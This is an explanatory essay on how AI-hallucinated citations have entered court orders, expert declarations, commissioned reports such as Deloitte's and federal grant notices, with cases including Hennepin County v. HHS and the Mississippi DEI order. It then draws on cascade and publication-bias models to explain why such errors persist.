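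The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had already apologised and disciplined her. The court also vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one without a draft from either side. Payne's conviction stands for now, but she will get a fresh ruling on whether she should have a new trial. The California court could have arranged a similar outcome for Torres, with the lawyer penalised and the court required to redo its reasoning.

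Five weeks later, the Georgia Court of Appeals faced the problem again in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman quotes the key passage in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the trial court's order, which misquoted cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case. The appeals court called the lawyer's conduct "troubling" and the trial court's failure to notice any of the errors "regrettable". It reminded lawyers and lower courts "yet again" of their duties when using AI, though the quoted passage does not mention the lawyer admitting to having used it.

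That order had other errors that may have been worse than the fake case. It cited federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and ignored Georgia precedent that the trial court had to follow. A clerk who looked up every citation would have caught the invented case and perhaps the misquotations, but it takes someone who knows the subject to notice that the order applied the wrong law.

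### Errors from the judge's own chambers

When false text comes from a judge's law clerks or interns, neither side gets a draft to object to.

On 20 July 2025 Judge Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His restraining order, which a clerk had drafted with help from Perplexity, named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case. It quoted phrases that are not in the law, such as "critical race theory". It also cited declarations from four people who, the appeal court later wrote, "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

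Mississippi's lawyers asked for clarification two days after the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes their motion, which lists the order's errors: wrong parties, unsupported allegations, phrases that are not in the statute, and the four absent declarations. Lawyers who had worked on the case would notice all of these without research. Wingate's replacement order carried the original date.

The corrected version still relied on *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of a federal appeal court. No such case exists, although the full citation, given in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), has a volume number, first page and pincite in the correct form. The quoted part of the state's motion does not mention *Cousins*, so the chambers may have fixed only the errors the state had complained about. The lawyers had apparently missed this one, but the reporters Vance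 and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, searched for the case and reported on 28 July that they could not find it.

The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket next to its replacement to complete the record. He refused on 1 August, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He called the errors clerical and relied on a rule that lets judges fix mistakes that don't affect the substance of a ruling. But four witnesses who may not exist seem to be more than a clerical error.

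His later reason for hiding the order, that nobody should cite it in future cases, is better. But he could have achieved that by marking the order as withdrawn and leaving it where people could read it. The appeal judges, who called themselves "lucky", could examine the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

Lawyers in a case cannot make a judge answer for errors in a ruling the way a judge can make them answer for fake citations. Christina Frohock, a law professor whom Vance and Bose interviewed, predicted that nobody would learn what had happened "unless an appellate court demands it". In October 2025, Charles Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, asked Judge Wingate about AI and received the explanation that the parties had not.

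By the time the case reached the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the restraining order had been replaced by a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocks a law while the case goes on. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That is almost impossible to establish from outside, because nobody could trust the written opinion, which is normally the best evidence of a judge's reasoning. The trial judge may have decided before the clerk opened Perplexity, in which case the fake authorities made no difference, or the draft may have shaped the judge's view of the case.

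On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the district court to reassign the case to another judge, a step that the Fifth Circuit itself calls extraordinary. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith's opinion described the earlier proceedings as "a botch job, to say the least". The third judge on the panel joined only the final paragraph, which contained the outcome, so only two judges endorsed the harshest language. The majority also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so the fabrications were not the only reason for the decision.

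The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. Officials can enforce it again while the new judge considers the case, so teachers and students who relied on the injunction lost its protection, partly because of mistakes they did not make.

On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit. His opinion misstated precedents and, as the ABA Journal notes, attributed made-up quotations to the defendants. He withdrew it in July, the same day Wingate withdrew his order. Neals told Grassley that the release of the draft was "human error", according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

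FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* explains that the intern who used ChatGPT had broken Neals's chambers' ban on AI, which was unwritten until then. Both judges told Grassley that their drafts normally go through several rounds of review. In each case someone posted the draft before those reviews, so the two incidents reveal little about how well the reviews work when people do them.

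### When each reader relies on another

Most of the people in these cases had some reason to think a citation was sound, but they were relying on others who had not looked it up either. K&L Gates had its outline from a lawyer at another firm. Torres's lawyer was writing up a ruling against her own client, apparently using the other side's authorities, and may have felt more like a secretary than an advocate. The commissioner had a draft from an officer of the court, and Bonar had a signed order.

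Adding more readers can even make this worse. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose that n people could each check a citation at a cost c, and that each loses L if nobody does. They act at the same time and cannot coordinate. If everyone checks with the same probability, and nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour, then:

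P(nobody checks) = (c/L)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of checking is a tenth of the harm from a missed fake, a single reader will always check. With two readers, each checks 90% of the time, and a fake gets past both 1% of the time. With five, each checks only about 44% of the time, and a fake gets past all of them 5.6% of the time.

Real courts differ from the model because people read the documents one after another, and some have far more reason to check than others. That is probably why Shahid's side found the fakes in the order against her. The model fits best when no one has a special stake in a citation. Torres's lawyer could have challenged *Twigg* while she was fighting the claim, but once she had lost and was writing up the ruling, she may no longer have considered it her concern.

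These errors are known because somebody checked, often by luck. Wilner was curious about a case he had not heard of, and the Georgia justices questioned a prosecutor's citations on their own initiative. Many trial court orders are never appealed, especially when the loser has no money or the amount at stake is small. The known cases therefore over-represent disputes that somebody kept fighting and obvious errors, such as naming plaintiffs who never sued. Torres's appeal had lapsed by August 2025, before anyone had told a court that *Twigg* was fake. If he had given up then, the order would have stood, and nothing on the public record would have shown that its precedents were invented.

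## How reports and public comments carry errors into policy

Judges can look up a precedent they doubt, but they usually have to ask an expert about a doubtful claim in psychology or computer science. People who rely on expert declarations and commissioned studies therefore tend to scrutinize them less closely than briefs, even though the references in them are no harder to look up.

### Expert evidence in *Kohls v. Ellison*

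Minnesota restricts the use of deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings of people) to harm a political candidate or sway an election. In 2024 Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law as a breach of free speech. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted two expert declarations about the dangers of deepfakes. One was by Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who directs Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, issued in January 2025.

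Hancock admitted using GPT-4o. He explained that he had asked it to turn his bullet points into paragraphs and had left "[cite]" in them as a reminder to add references later, as the law firm Dechert (2024) recounts. GPT-4o filled in references of its own, and he did not notice. One of the missing references was to an article Hancock himself had written, according to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025).

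Hancock never meant to ask the model for sources. He knew the research and only had to type in the titles. The common advice that experts should use AI only on subjects they know well enough to spot a mistake would not have helped, because Hancock agreed with what the paragraphs said and nothing in them prompted him to check the references more closely.

Ellison's lawyers did not catch the errors either. A lawyer who hires a Stanford professor to explain deepfakes is unlikely to question whether the professor's sources exist. Kohls and Franson's lawyers, who were on the opposing side, had a reason to question them. They seem to have accepted that Hancock was qualified, but they alleged that his declaration contained fabricated material. The attorney general's office asked him about it only after that allegation.

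Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and that Hancock stood by his claims. She still excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one, because citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that Hancock normally uses reference software to check citations in his academic papers but had not done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury.

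A judge who can't evaluate the research has to rely on the expert's care, and the references are one of the few parts of the work that a non-expert can check. Three wrong references can therefore justify excluding everything, though this may seem harsh when the claims they supported may all have been true. The state also kept its other expert, whose declaration Provinzino admitted. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

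Experts can also sign reports that contain a lawyer's errors. In a federal case in Washington State, a lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, which she claimed not to understand how to use. The experts had apparently not checked the citations. The court excluded one of the reports as inherently unreliable, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). Judges give more weight to an expert's account of the research than to a lawyer's, which they expect to favour the client, but in this case the reports the experts signed were partly the lawyer's work.

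### Commissioned and official reports

When a government commissions a report, no opposing lawyer checks the footnotes. In May 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador released a Health Human Resources Plan that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for about C$1.6 million. The plan projected staffing in 21 health occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). Six months later, the small news outlet The Independent revealed that the plan contained false citations, in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*.

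Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* reports at least four non-existent papers in the plan's 526 pages, counting only those that reporters found. CTV News reported that one of the papers supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers inside the province and overseas, a choice that a province short of nurses has to make. Fortune (2025) adds that false citations supported the plan's cost-effectiveness analyses, and that some credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on.

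The government asked Deloitte to check its own work, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. Deloitte admitted using AI for "a small number of research citations". It promised to correct them and said the findings would not change. This was the province's second such case in two months. In September 2025, Radio-Canada found false references in the Education Accord, a long-term plan for the province's schools. One was to a film called *Schoolyard Games*, which exists only as a made-up example in a University of Victoria style guide.

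Firstpost's *After Australia, Deloitte’s AI scandal in Canada* notes that Deloitte's Australian firm had been in similar trouble a few weeks before the Canadian story. Its review of Australia's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations cited nonexistent research and quoted words that were not in the court judgment it named. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o and listed 127 references instead of 141. The difference is only a rough guide to the number of false references, because Deloitte could have replaced some and dropped others for different reasons. The recommendations stayed the same, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

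Public bodies also make these errors in reports they write themselves. *Der Spiegel* reported that researchers at a German university had found 26 faulty footnotes among 492 in a threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The faulty footnotes make the report harder to verify, but they don't by themselves show that ENISA misjudged the threats. A wrong web address is a less serious error than an invented study if the cyberattack it was cited for really happened.

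In the United States, the *MAHA Report* of May 2025 assessed children's health for the White House under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its first version had 522 footnotes. The Washington Post found that at least 21 of the links were dead and that several of the cited studies did not exist (HealthDay, 2026). The administration replaced faulty references, which it called formatting errors, and kept the report's conclusions.

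In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy after the news site News24 found that at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. The draft was still open for public comment, so officials could start again before anyone had to follow it.

The counts are a poor basis for ranking these documents because News24 counted non-existent academic papers, while the German researchers counted bad footnotes. A dead link may also just mean that a website has moved a page. Only Deloitte, ENISA and the South African minister acknowledged AI use or treated it as the likely cause. For the *MAHA Report*, AI use is inferred from the references.

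Neither Deloitte nor the White House changed a conclusion when it corrected its references. Chris Bruce, a Newfoundland resident, thinks this is the real problem. He complained about the health plan to the province's accounting regulator, which has opened an investigation, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. He called adding citations with AI "a very backwards way to do research", because researchers should read the literature first and draw their conclusions from it.

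If the consultants based a conclusion partly on a study, they should be a little less confident in it once they can no longer cite that study. If their confidence doesn't change, they may have enough other evidence, which they can then show, or they may have reached the conclusion first and looked for support afterwards. In the second case, the conclusion may still be right, because consultants often know things from experience that no journal has published. But the report should present it as the consultants' judgment, so that the government can decide how much weight to give it.

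### Where AI enters rulemaking

AI can now be involved at nearly every stage of notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual route to a binding US regulation.

The agency's staff start by drafting a proposed rule and a *preamble*, which sets out the reasons and evidence for it. If the rule is important enough, a White House office reviews it. The agency then publishes the proposed rule and preamble in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. A model that helps write the preamble can insert a false claim before anyone outside the government has commented, but the public will see the claim while the agency can still change the rule.

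Anyone may then comment, usually for 30 to 60 days and mostly through a government website. AI makes it easy to write these comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal. When Weiss asked people to tell his comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

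After the comment deadline, staff or contractors remove duplicates, group the rest by topic and summarise the arguments for the officials who decide what to change. For years, agencies have used software to match identical form letters, and language models can also group comments that make the same argument in different words. Once the officials have decided, staff write the final rule and a new preamble that replies to the significant comments. AI can draft those replies too.

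An error in the final preamble is harder to correct than one in the proposal, because the comment period has closed. Someone who spots it can petition the agency or sue, but the rule is already law or about to be. An agency using AI to save time therefore takes less risk by using it on the proposal than on the replies to comments, provided that people read the proposal.

The US Department of Transportation has gone furthest in public with using AI to write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft them with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. Staff heard in a demonstration that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough," and said they did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. That standard is worrying for aircraft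 safety, where a fluent paragraph with a wrong figure could pass for good enough, though it may be sensible for a notice that corrects a form number.

Other parts of the government have used AI to choose which rules to remove. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The housing department had used it to make decisions about more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times, treating correct wording as non-compliant.

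### False comments and false summaries

An agency's software can accurately summarise a comment that contains a false claim. For example, a trade association might submit a comment citing an invented study that found no injuries from a product. The summary would accurately report that the association had cited such a study. To find the error, someone has to look outside the docket (the agency's file of comments) and search the scientific literature.

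A summary can also misreport comments that are true. It might count a group's conditional support as opposition, or lose a technical objection among general complaints. These errors are easier to check for because staff can compare the summary with the comments. Commenters are also likely to notice when the final rule contains no reply to their comment.

If an agency relies on an invented study, it has a legal problem because its reasons conflict with the real evidence. If a summary omits a significant objection, the agency may fail to answer it, and a court can send the rule back for that reason even if every sentence in the preamble is true.

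Even a tool that rarely misfiles comments can misfile one that the agency has to answer. Suppose that 40 comments in a docket raise points that need an answer, and that the tool misfiles 2% of comments at random. The chance that it misfiles at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Staff are likely to read long submissions from companies, states and well-known campaign groups in full whatever the tool does. The comments most at risk are therefore those from people unknown to the agency, and notice and comment is supposed to give those people a say.

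No final regulation is publicly known to have adopted a false claim from an AI-written comment, but fake comments are well documented. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake, many of them submitted under the names of real people who had not agreed to it. Those comments were fraudulent because they misrepresented who sent them, so their claims weren't necessarily false. A genuine comment can also contain false claims, for example when someone cites an invented study believing it is real.

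The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no AI error has passed from a public comment into a final rule. A rule's preamble often attributes a claim to "one commenter" without giving the commenter's source, and agencies don't generally record which comments people wrote with AI. To confirm a case, someone would have to trace a claim in a final rule back to a comment, then show that the claim is false and that AI wrote it. An agency adopts a commenter's claim when it uses the claim to justify the rule, not when it merely reports that the commenter made it.

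### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

The best-documented US case of invented references in a funding policy involves the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which announced new conditions for its teen pregnancy grants without taking public comments. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts grants from notice and comment, so HHS did not have to publish a draft first.

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in a law for the 2010 financial year and gave it $101 million for 2026. Most of the money, known as Tier 1, must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. A smaller share, Tier 2, pays for testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications for both kinds of grant. Applicants now had to include abstinence education, avoid anything that would "normalize" teenage sex, and teach "body literacy", by which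 HHS meant an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which were due to run until 2028.

After losing their grants, two counties and a branch of Planned Parenthood sued together with a sex education group. Their evidence included a declaration by one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, about the seven articles cited in the notices' footnotes. The declaration is attached to Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

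| Article as HHS cited it | What the plaintiffs found |
|---|---|
| Hall and others, 2012, on the causes of unintended pregnancy | Not in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
| Klaus, 2004, on abstinence and fertility awareness among at-risk youth | Not in the publisher's online library or among Klaus's listed papers |
| Polis and Zabin, 2012, on fertility knowledge and pregnancy risk | Not in the journal issue; they published a similar title in another journal |
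| Manhart and others, 2011, on overlapping sexual relationships among adolescents | Not in the journal issue; Manhart published a similar title elsewhere, about people aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and others, 2012, on fertility awareness as family planning | Not in the journal issue; the similar real article reviews how well such methods work |
| O'Donnell, 2009, on the definition of health promotion | Exact match |
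| Hebert-Beirne and others, 2017, on teaching pelvic health in schools | Exact match |

The Manhart reference is the most troubling of these. HHS cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex, and the title in the notices ends with "Among Adolescents". The real title ends with "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", so the article is about adults. A reader who knew the researchers' names might well have accepted the reference, because those researchers study this kind of subject. HHS also cited the Sinai article for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, which a review of family planning methods would not establish.

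A legal assistant was able to find this out. She started with Google on 4 July, eleven days after HHS published the notices, and then checked the journals' contents pages and the researchers' own lists of publications. The page numbers were an extra clue for the Hall article, because HHS gave them as 1 to 8 but the printed articles in that issue start at page 388.

The evidence that HHS cited a non-existent source is stronger for Hall than for Klaus, because a journal's contents page should list every article in the issue. The supposed publisher of the Klaus study is a campaign group, which might never have posted a pamphlet it printed in 2004 on its website. But HHS could have settled the matter by producing a copy, and it did not rebut the plaintiffs' evidence.

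No one at HHS has admitted on the record that AI wrote the references. The plaintiffs argued that the pattern of errors made this a reasonable inference, and Judge Christopher Cooper came close to agreeing. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but made no finding about how they got into the document.

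### What the false citations contributed to the ruling

Cooper had to decide whether the new policy was probably *arbitrary and capricious*, the ground on which US courts most often overturn an agency's decision. An agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that conflicts with its evidence, or makes a decision too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. A judge may not overturn a policy just because they prefer another, so HHS was free to favour abstinence as long as it stayed within the law and explained itself reasonably.

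Cooper found that the policy would probably fail for several reasons, most of them unrelated to the footnotes. HHS had not defined terms such as "normalize", so grant holders could not tell what it had banned. It had imposed abstinence education on the whole programme, although Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for it. It had cut Tier 1 grants from five years to two without mentioning its earlier view that short grants don't leave enough time to build local partnerships. The 61-page opinion covers the false citations in one sentence and a quotation from Talmor's declaration. Cooper would very probably have ruled the same way without them.

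The faulty references did matter to the part of the ruling on body literacy. HHS itself had written of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and the plaintiffs knew of no programme that taught the subject as the notices required, so the footnotes were much of the scientific support HHS had offered. Five of the seven references were faulty. The other two were an article defining health promotion and a study of how a pelvic health course affected girls' knowledge. Judging by their titles, neither shows that body literacy prevents pregnancies.

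During the lawsuit, HHS also could not do as Deloitte had done and supply better references for the same conclusions, because a court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested milder readings of the policy, such as that not every programme had to address abstinence. Cooper replied in his opinion that these were the lawyer's ideas and not the agency's. Studies that HHS found after its decision would presumably meet the same objection. HHS could still withdraw the notices and, if it has real evidence, issue new ones based on it.

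This rule gives an agency more reason to check its references than a consultancy has, because a court can strike down the agency's policy for relying on bad evidence even if better evidence exists. But the rule only works if somebody sues. The plaintiffs here had lost their funding and had experienced lawyers, and the legal assistant who checked the footnotes regularly checks them in briefs and regulatory comments. If an agency notice only annoys people, its footnotes may never be checked this way.

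### What the injunction left in place

On 19 August 2026, Cooper granted a preliminary injunction that gave the plaintiffs only part of what they wanted (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). While the case continues, HHS may not apply the new conditions, including through the two notices, but it may invite applications again under the old ones. Cooper had not yet seen the full administrative record, and he warned that his tentative conclusions might change. He gave both sides until 1 September to propose a schedule for the rest of the case.

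Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants. The Tucker Act sends many contract claims against the US government to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and it was unclear whether these grants counted as contracts. If he ordered HHS to pay and a higher court later ruled that he lacked the power, the government might never get the money back. He also thought that blocking the notices would help the plaintiffs somewhat, because they could compete for new grants on equal terms.

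News coverage blurred this distinction. HealthDay reported that the ruling "may block funding cuts for now", but the cuts HHS had already made stayed in force. A county can therefore win an argument about invented evidence and still have to close the programme that the evidence was meant to discredit. King County in Washington State had told the court that its study would run out of money within two months and that three years of research would largely go to waste. Planned Parenthood had begun laying off staff.

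In late September, with days left in the financial year, HHS had still not spent most of the money, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). In October, Hennepin County's lawyers alleged that the administration had illegally awarded programme funds, out of public view and unusually quickly, to a contractor with links to President Trump (Fitzgerald, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*, 2026).

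## Why errors last after an authority adopts them

*Entrenchment* happens when an adopted error becomes hard to remove because others rely on it or because rules protect the decision that contains it. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Later readers defer to whoever issued the statement. Rules of precedent and finality protect a decision even when people know it is wrong. People who repeat a claim leave out its qualifications, so it sounds more certain. Published corrections often fail to reach those who copied the error.

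All of this happened long before language models, and the best evidence comes from medicine, water statistics and the US Supreme Court.

### Information cascades

A lawyer who cites a ruling because other lawyers have cited it may be acting sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible imitation can leave a crowd wrong. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new kind of seed. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

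Suppose adopting is the right choice, but nobody knows this, and both options look equally likely to be right at the start. Each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first person follows their own evidence, so the second can work out what it was. If it agrees with the second person's own evidence, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

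If the first two people made the same choice, the third should copy them even when their own evidence points the other way. The first choice certainly reflected real evidence and the second probably did too, which together outweigh one contrary signal. Since the third person would copy them either way, later people can't infer the third person's evidence from that choice. The fourth person and everyone after are therefore in the same position, which is called an *information cascade*.

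After two people, there is a 59.5% chance of a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of a wrong one, and a 21% chance that the two chose differently, in which case the third person starts afresh. If p is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is:

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

For p = 0.7, this is 0.39/1.58, or about 25%. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of thousands does only slightly better. If eleven people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. The crowd does worse than those eleven, despite having far more evidence, because the people who join a cascade never reveal theirs.

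An authority can start a cascade by itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the person with the most accurate evidence decides first, everyone else copies them, even if the difference in accuracy is small. If a court is right 75% of the time and each later reader alone would be right 70% of the time, every reader should follow the court, and they will all be wrong in a quarter of cases.

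But a small amount of new public information can break a cascade, because it depends on the evidence of a few early people, however many have joined since. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which each person's evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if one public signal appears per thousand people on average, and to 98% with ten, even though each signal is no more reliable than one person's private evidence.

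### Where courts and agencies differ from the model

Courts and agencies ought to do better than the people in the model, because they publish their reasons. A reader of a judicial opinion can look up the cases it cites, which nobody in the model can do, and the result is usually far more than 70% reliable. But people in the model receive their evidence without effort, while a lawyer has to spend time looking up a case. The typical member of a legal cascade is therefore probably someone who never looked up the case, rather than someone who suppressed doubts about it.

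Precedent also makes legal errors less fragile than the model implies. A lower court must follow a binding holding even if the judge is convinced it is wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from conformity that people enforce with sanctions, or that benefits people because others conform too. Binding precedent seems closer to these kinds of conformity, which grow stronger as more people join. A precedent can survive information that would quickly end a fashion, and remain in force until the court that set it, or a higher one, overrules it.

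Even a decision that nobody else has to follow can last, because courts reopen a judgment only on narrow grounds once the time for an appeal has passed. Torres's order survived even a timely appeal because he had forfeited the point about the invented cases. Making judgments easier to undo would harm people who need to remarry after a divorce or sell a house they won in court without fearing that someone will reopen the case. Regulations are similarly protected, since an agency usually has to go through notice and comment again to correct a rule.

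In the model, a better-informed person who decides late can break a wrong cascade, so it may be best for the least informed to decide first. The court hierarchy has the advantage of roughly following that order, since a busy trial judge rules before a panel with more time. But the panel can help only if somebody appeals.

### "Frightening and high"

Precedent protects a court's rulings on the law. A court's statements about the world, such as how often released prisoners reoffend, generally don't bind other courts in the same way, but judges may still rely on them.

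In 2003 the US Supreme Court upheld Alaska's sex offender register and described the risk that sex offenders will commit new crimes as "frightening and high". *Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the claim to its source. Each step is described in a summary of the paper, *how the supreme court used a made up statistic*, by the Florida Action Committee, which campaigns against such registers. The Court had relied on a 1988 manual for practitioners. The manual cited a single source, an article in *Psychology Today*, which asserted that most untreated sex offenders commit more offences after prison, "as many as 80%". The article gave no reference for this. It was about a treatment programme in an Oregon prison, and its author was a counsellor who ran the programme.

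Ellman and Ellman put part of the blame on a brief in which the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, had misrepresented the research. They wrote that the court's endorsement "transformed random opinions by self-interested nonexperts into definitive studies".

The phrase then spread through the lower courts, appearing in more than 100 of their opinions by 2017, according to *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court’s Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*, an article in The New York Times. That year, a lawyer defending a North Carolina law that kept sex offenders off social media told the Supreme Court that it had itself recognised the high rate at which sex offenders reoffend. He was citing the Court's own statement as evidence, without mentioning the magazine or the word "untreated".

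We can't tell from a count of opinions how many cases the phrase decided, because some judges may have quoted it in passing and would have upheld the same law without it. Reoffending is also hard to summarise in one number, because the rate depends on factors such as which crimes count and how long researchers follow people after release. But the lower courts were free to ask for better evidence, and many seem to have accepted the Supreme Court's phrase as enough. They probably did so more out of deference than because the formal rules of precedent required it.

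The Solicitor General's brief was an *amicus brief*, which someone who is not a party to a case files to inform or persuade the court. *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (Larsen, 2014) examined how Supreme Court justices use these briefs as sources of fact. The justices did so 124 times between the 2008 and 2013 terms, according to ABA Journal's *Some SCOTUS amicus briefs cite unsupported 'facts'*. In *Testimony Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court*, Larsen told a panel on court reform about an unpublished update, which found 277 such citations in decisions from 2014 to 2018, half of all citations to amicus briefs. If Larsen counted the same way both times, the yearly number more than doubled.

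Larsen's main concern is that the justices cite the brief as their authority instead of the source behind it. In a 2013 copyright case, Justice Stephen Breyer cited a brief for the claim that American libraries hold 200 million books published abroad. The brief had taken the number from a blog post, and the blog has since closed, according to The Week's *SCOTUS doesn't bother to fact check its sources*. The number may well be about right, but a reader who follows Breyer's citation finds a Supreme Court filing, which looks much more reliable than a blog, and may check no further.

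Opponents are also a weaker check on these briefs than on trial evidence. Amicus facts reach the Supreme Court at the last minute, long after the trial, when nobody can cross-examine a witness about them. Most of these briefs predate chatbots, so this route into rulings doesn't depend on AI, but an invented study in an AI-assisted amicus brief could take it too.

### When contrary evidence stays out of sight

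People in a cascade hide their own evidence when they copy others. In science, contrary evidence can also stay hidden because nobody publishes it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this can turn a false claim into an accepted fact.

In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly until the scientific community is sure enough to stop. Tests of a false claim come out positive with probability α, and tests of a true claim come out negative with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs correctly from what they read, but they don't know that some negative results are missing. Each published positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and each published negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α).

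With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 12, and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.42. A reader who starts at 50% confidence reaches 92% after one positive result and more than 99.9% after three in a row. It takes almost three published negative results to cancel one published positive result. Nissen and colleagues found that with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a false claim will probably become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

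Real publication rates can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Only 3 of the 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another 5 were published in a form that made them look positive.

Demanding more evidence doesn't help if too few negative results get published, because the average new paper then strengthens belief in the false claim. Nissen and colleagues are more hopeful about claims that are close to acceptance, because a result that contradicts what everyone believes is interesting and journals may want to publish it.

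Something similar could happen with invented cases, although the model doesn't cover citation searches. A lawyer who searches for a case and can't find it will usually cite another one and tell nobody, so the next reader sees the citations to the case but not the failed searches. However, a failed search is much stronger evidence than a failed experiment. One negative result lowers the confidence of the reader in the example from 92% to about 83%, while one well-publicised failed search can discredit a fake precedent entirely.

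Scientists can also ignore published results that contradict a claim. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected 242 papers that discussed a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Ten of the papers contained original data on whether β amyloid was abnormally present. The four that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them.

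One laboratory wrote all four of the supportive papers and two of the neglected ones, so loyalty to that laboratory doesn't explain the pattern. The laboratory itself never again cited one of its own contrary papers, though it cited original data on the protein 104 times. No one had published a rebuttal of the contrary data either. Most scientists probably never saw it, because 95% of the citation chains ran through four review articles by one research group.

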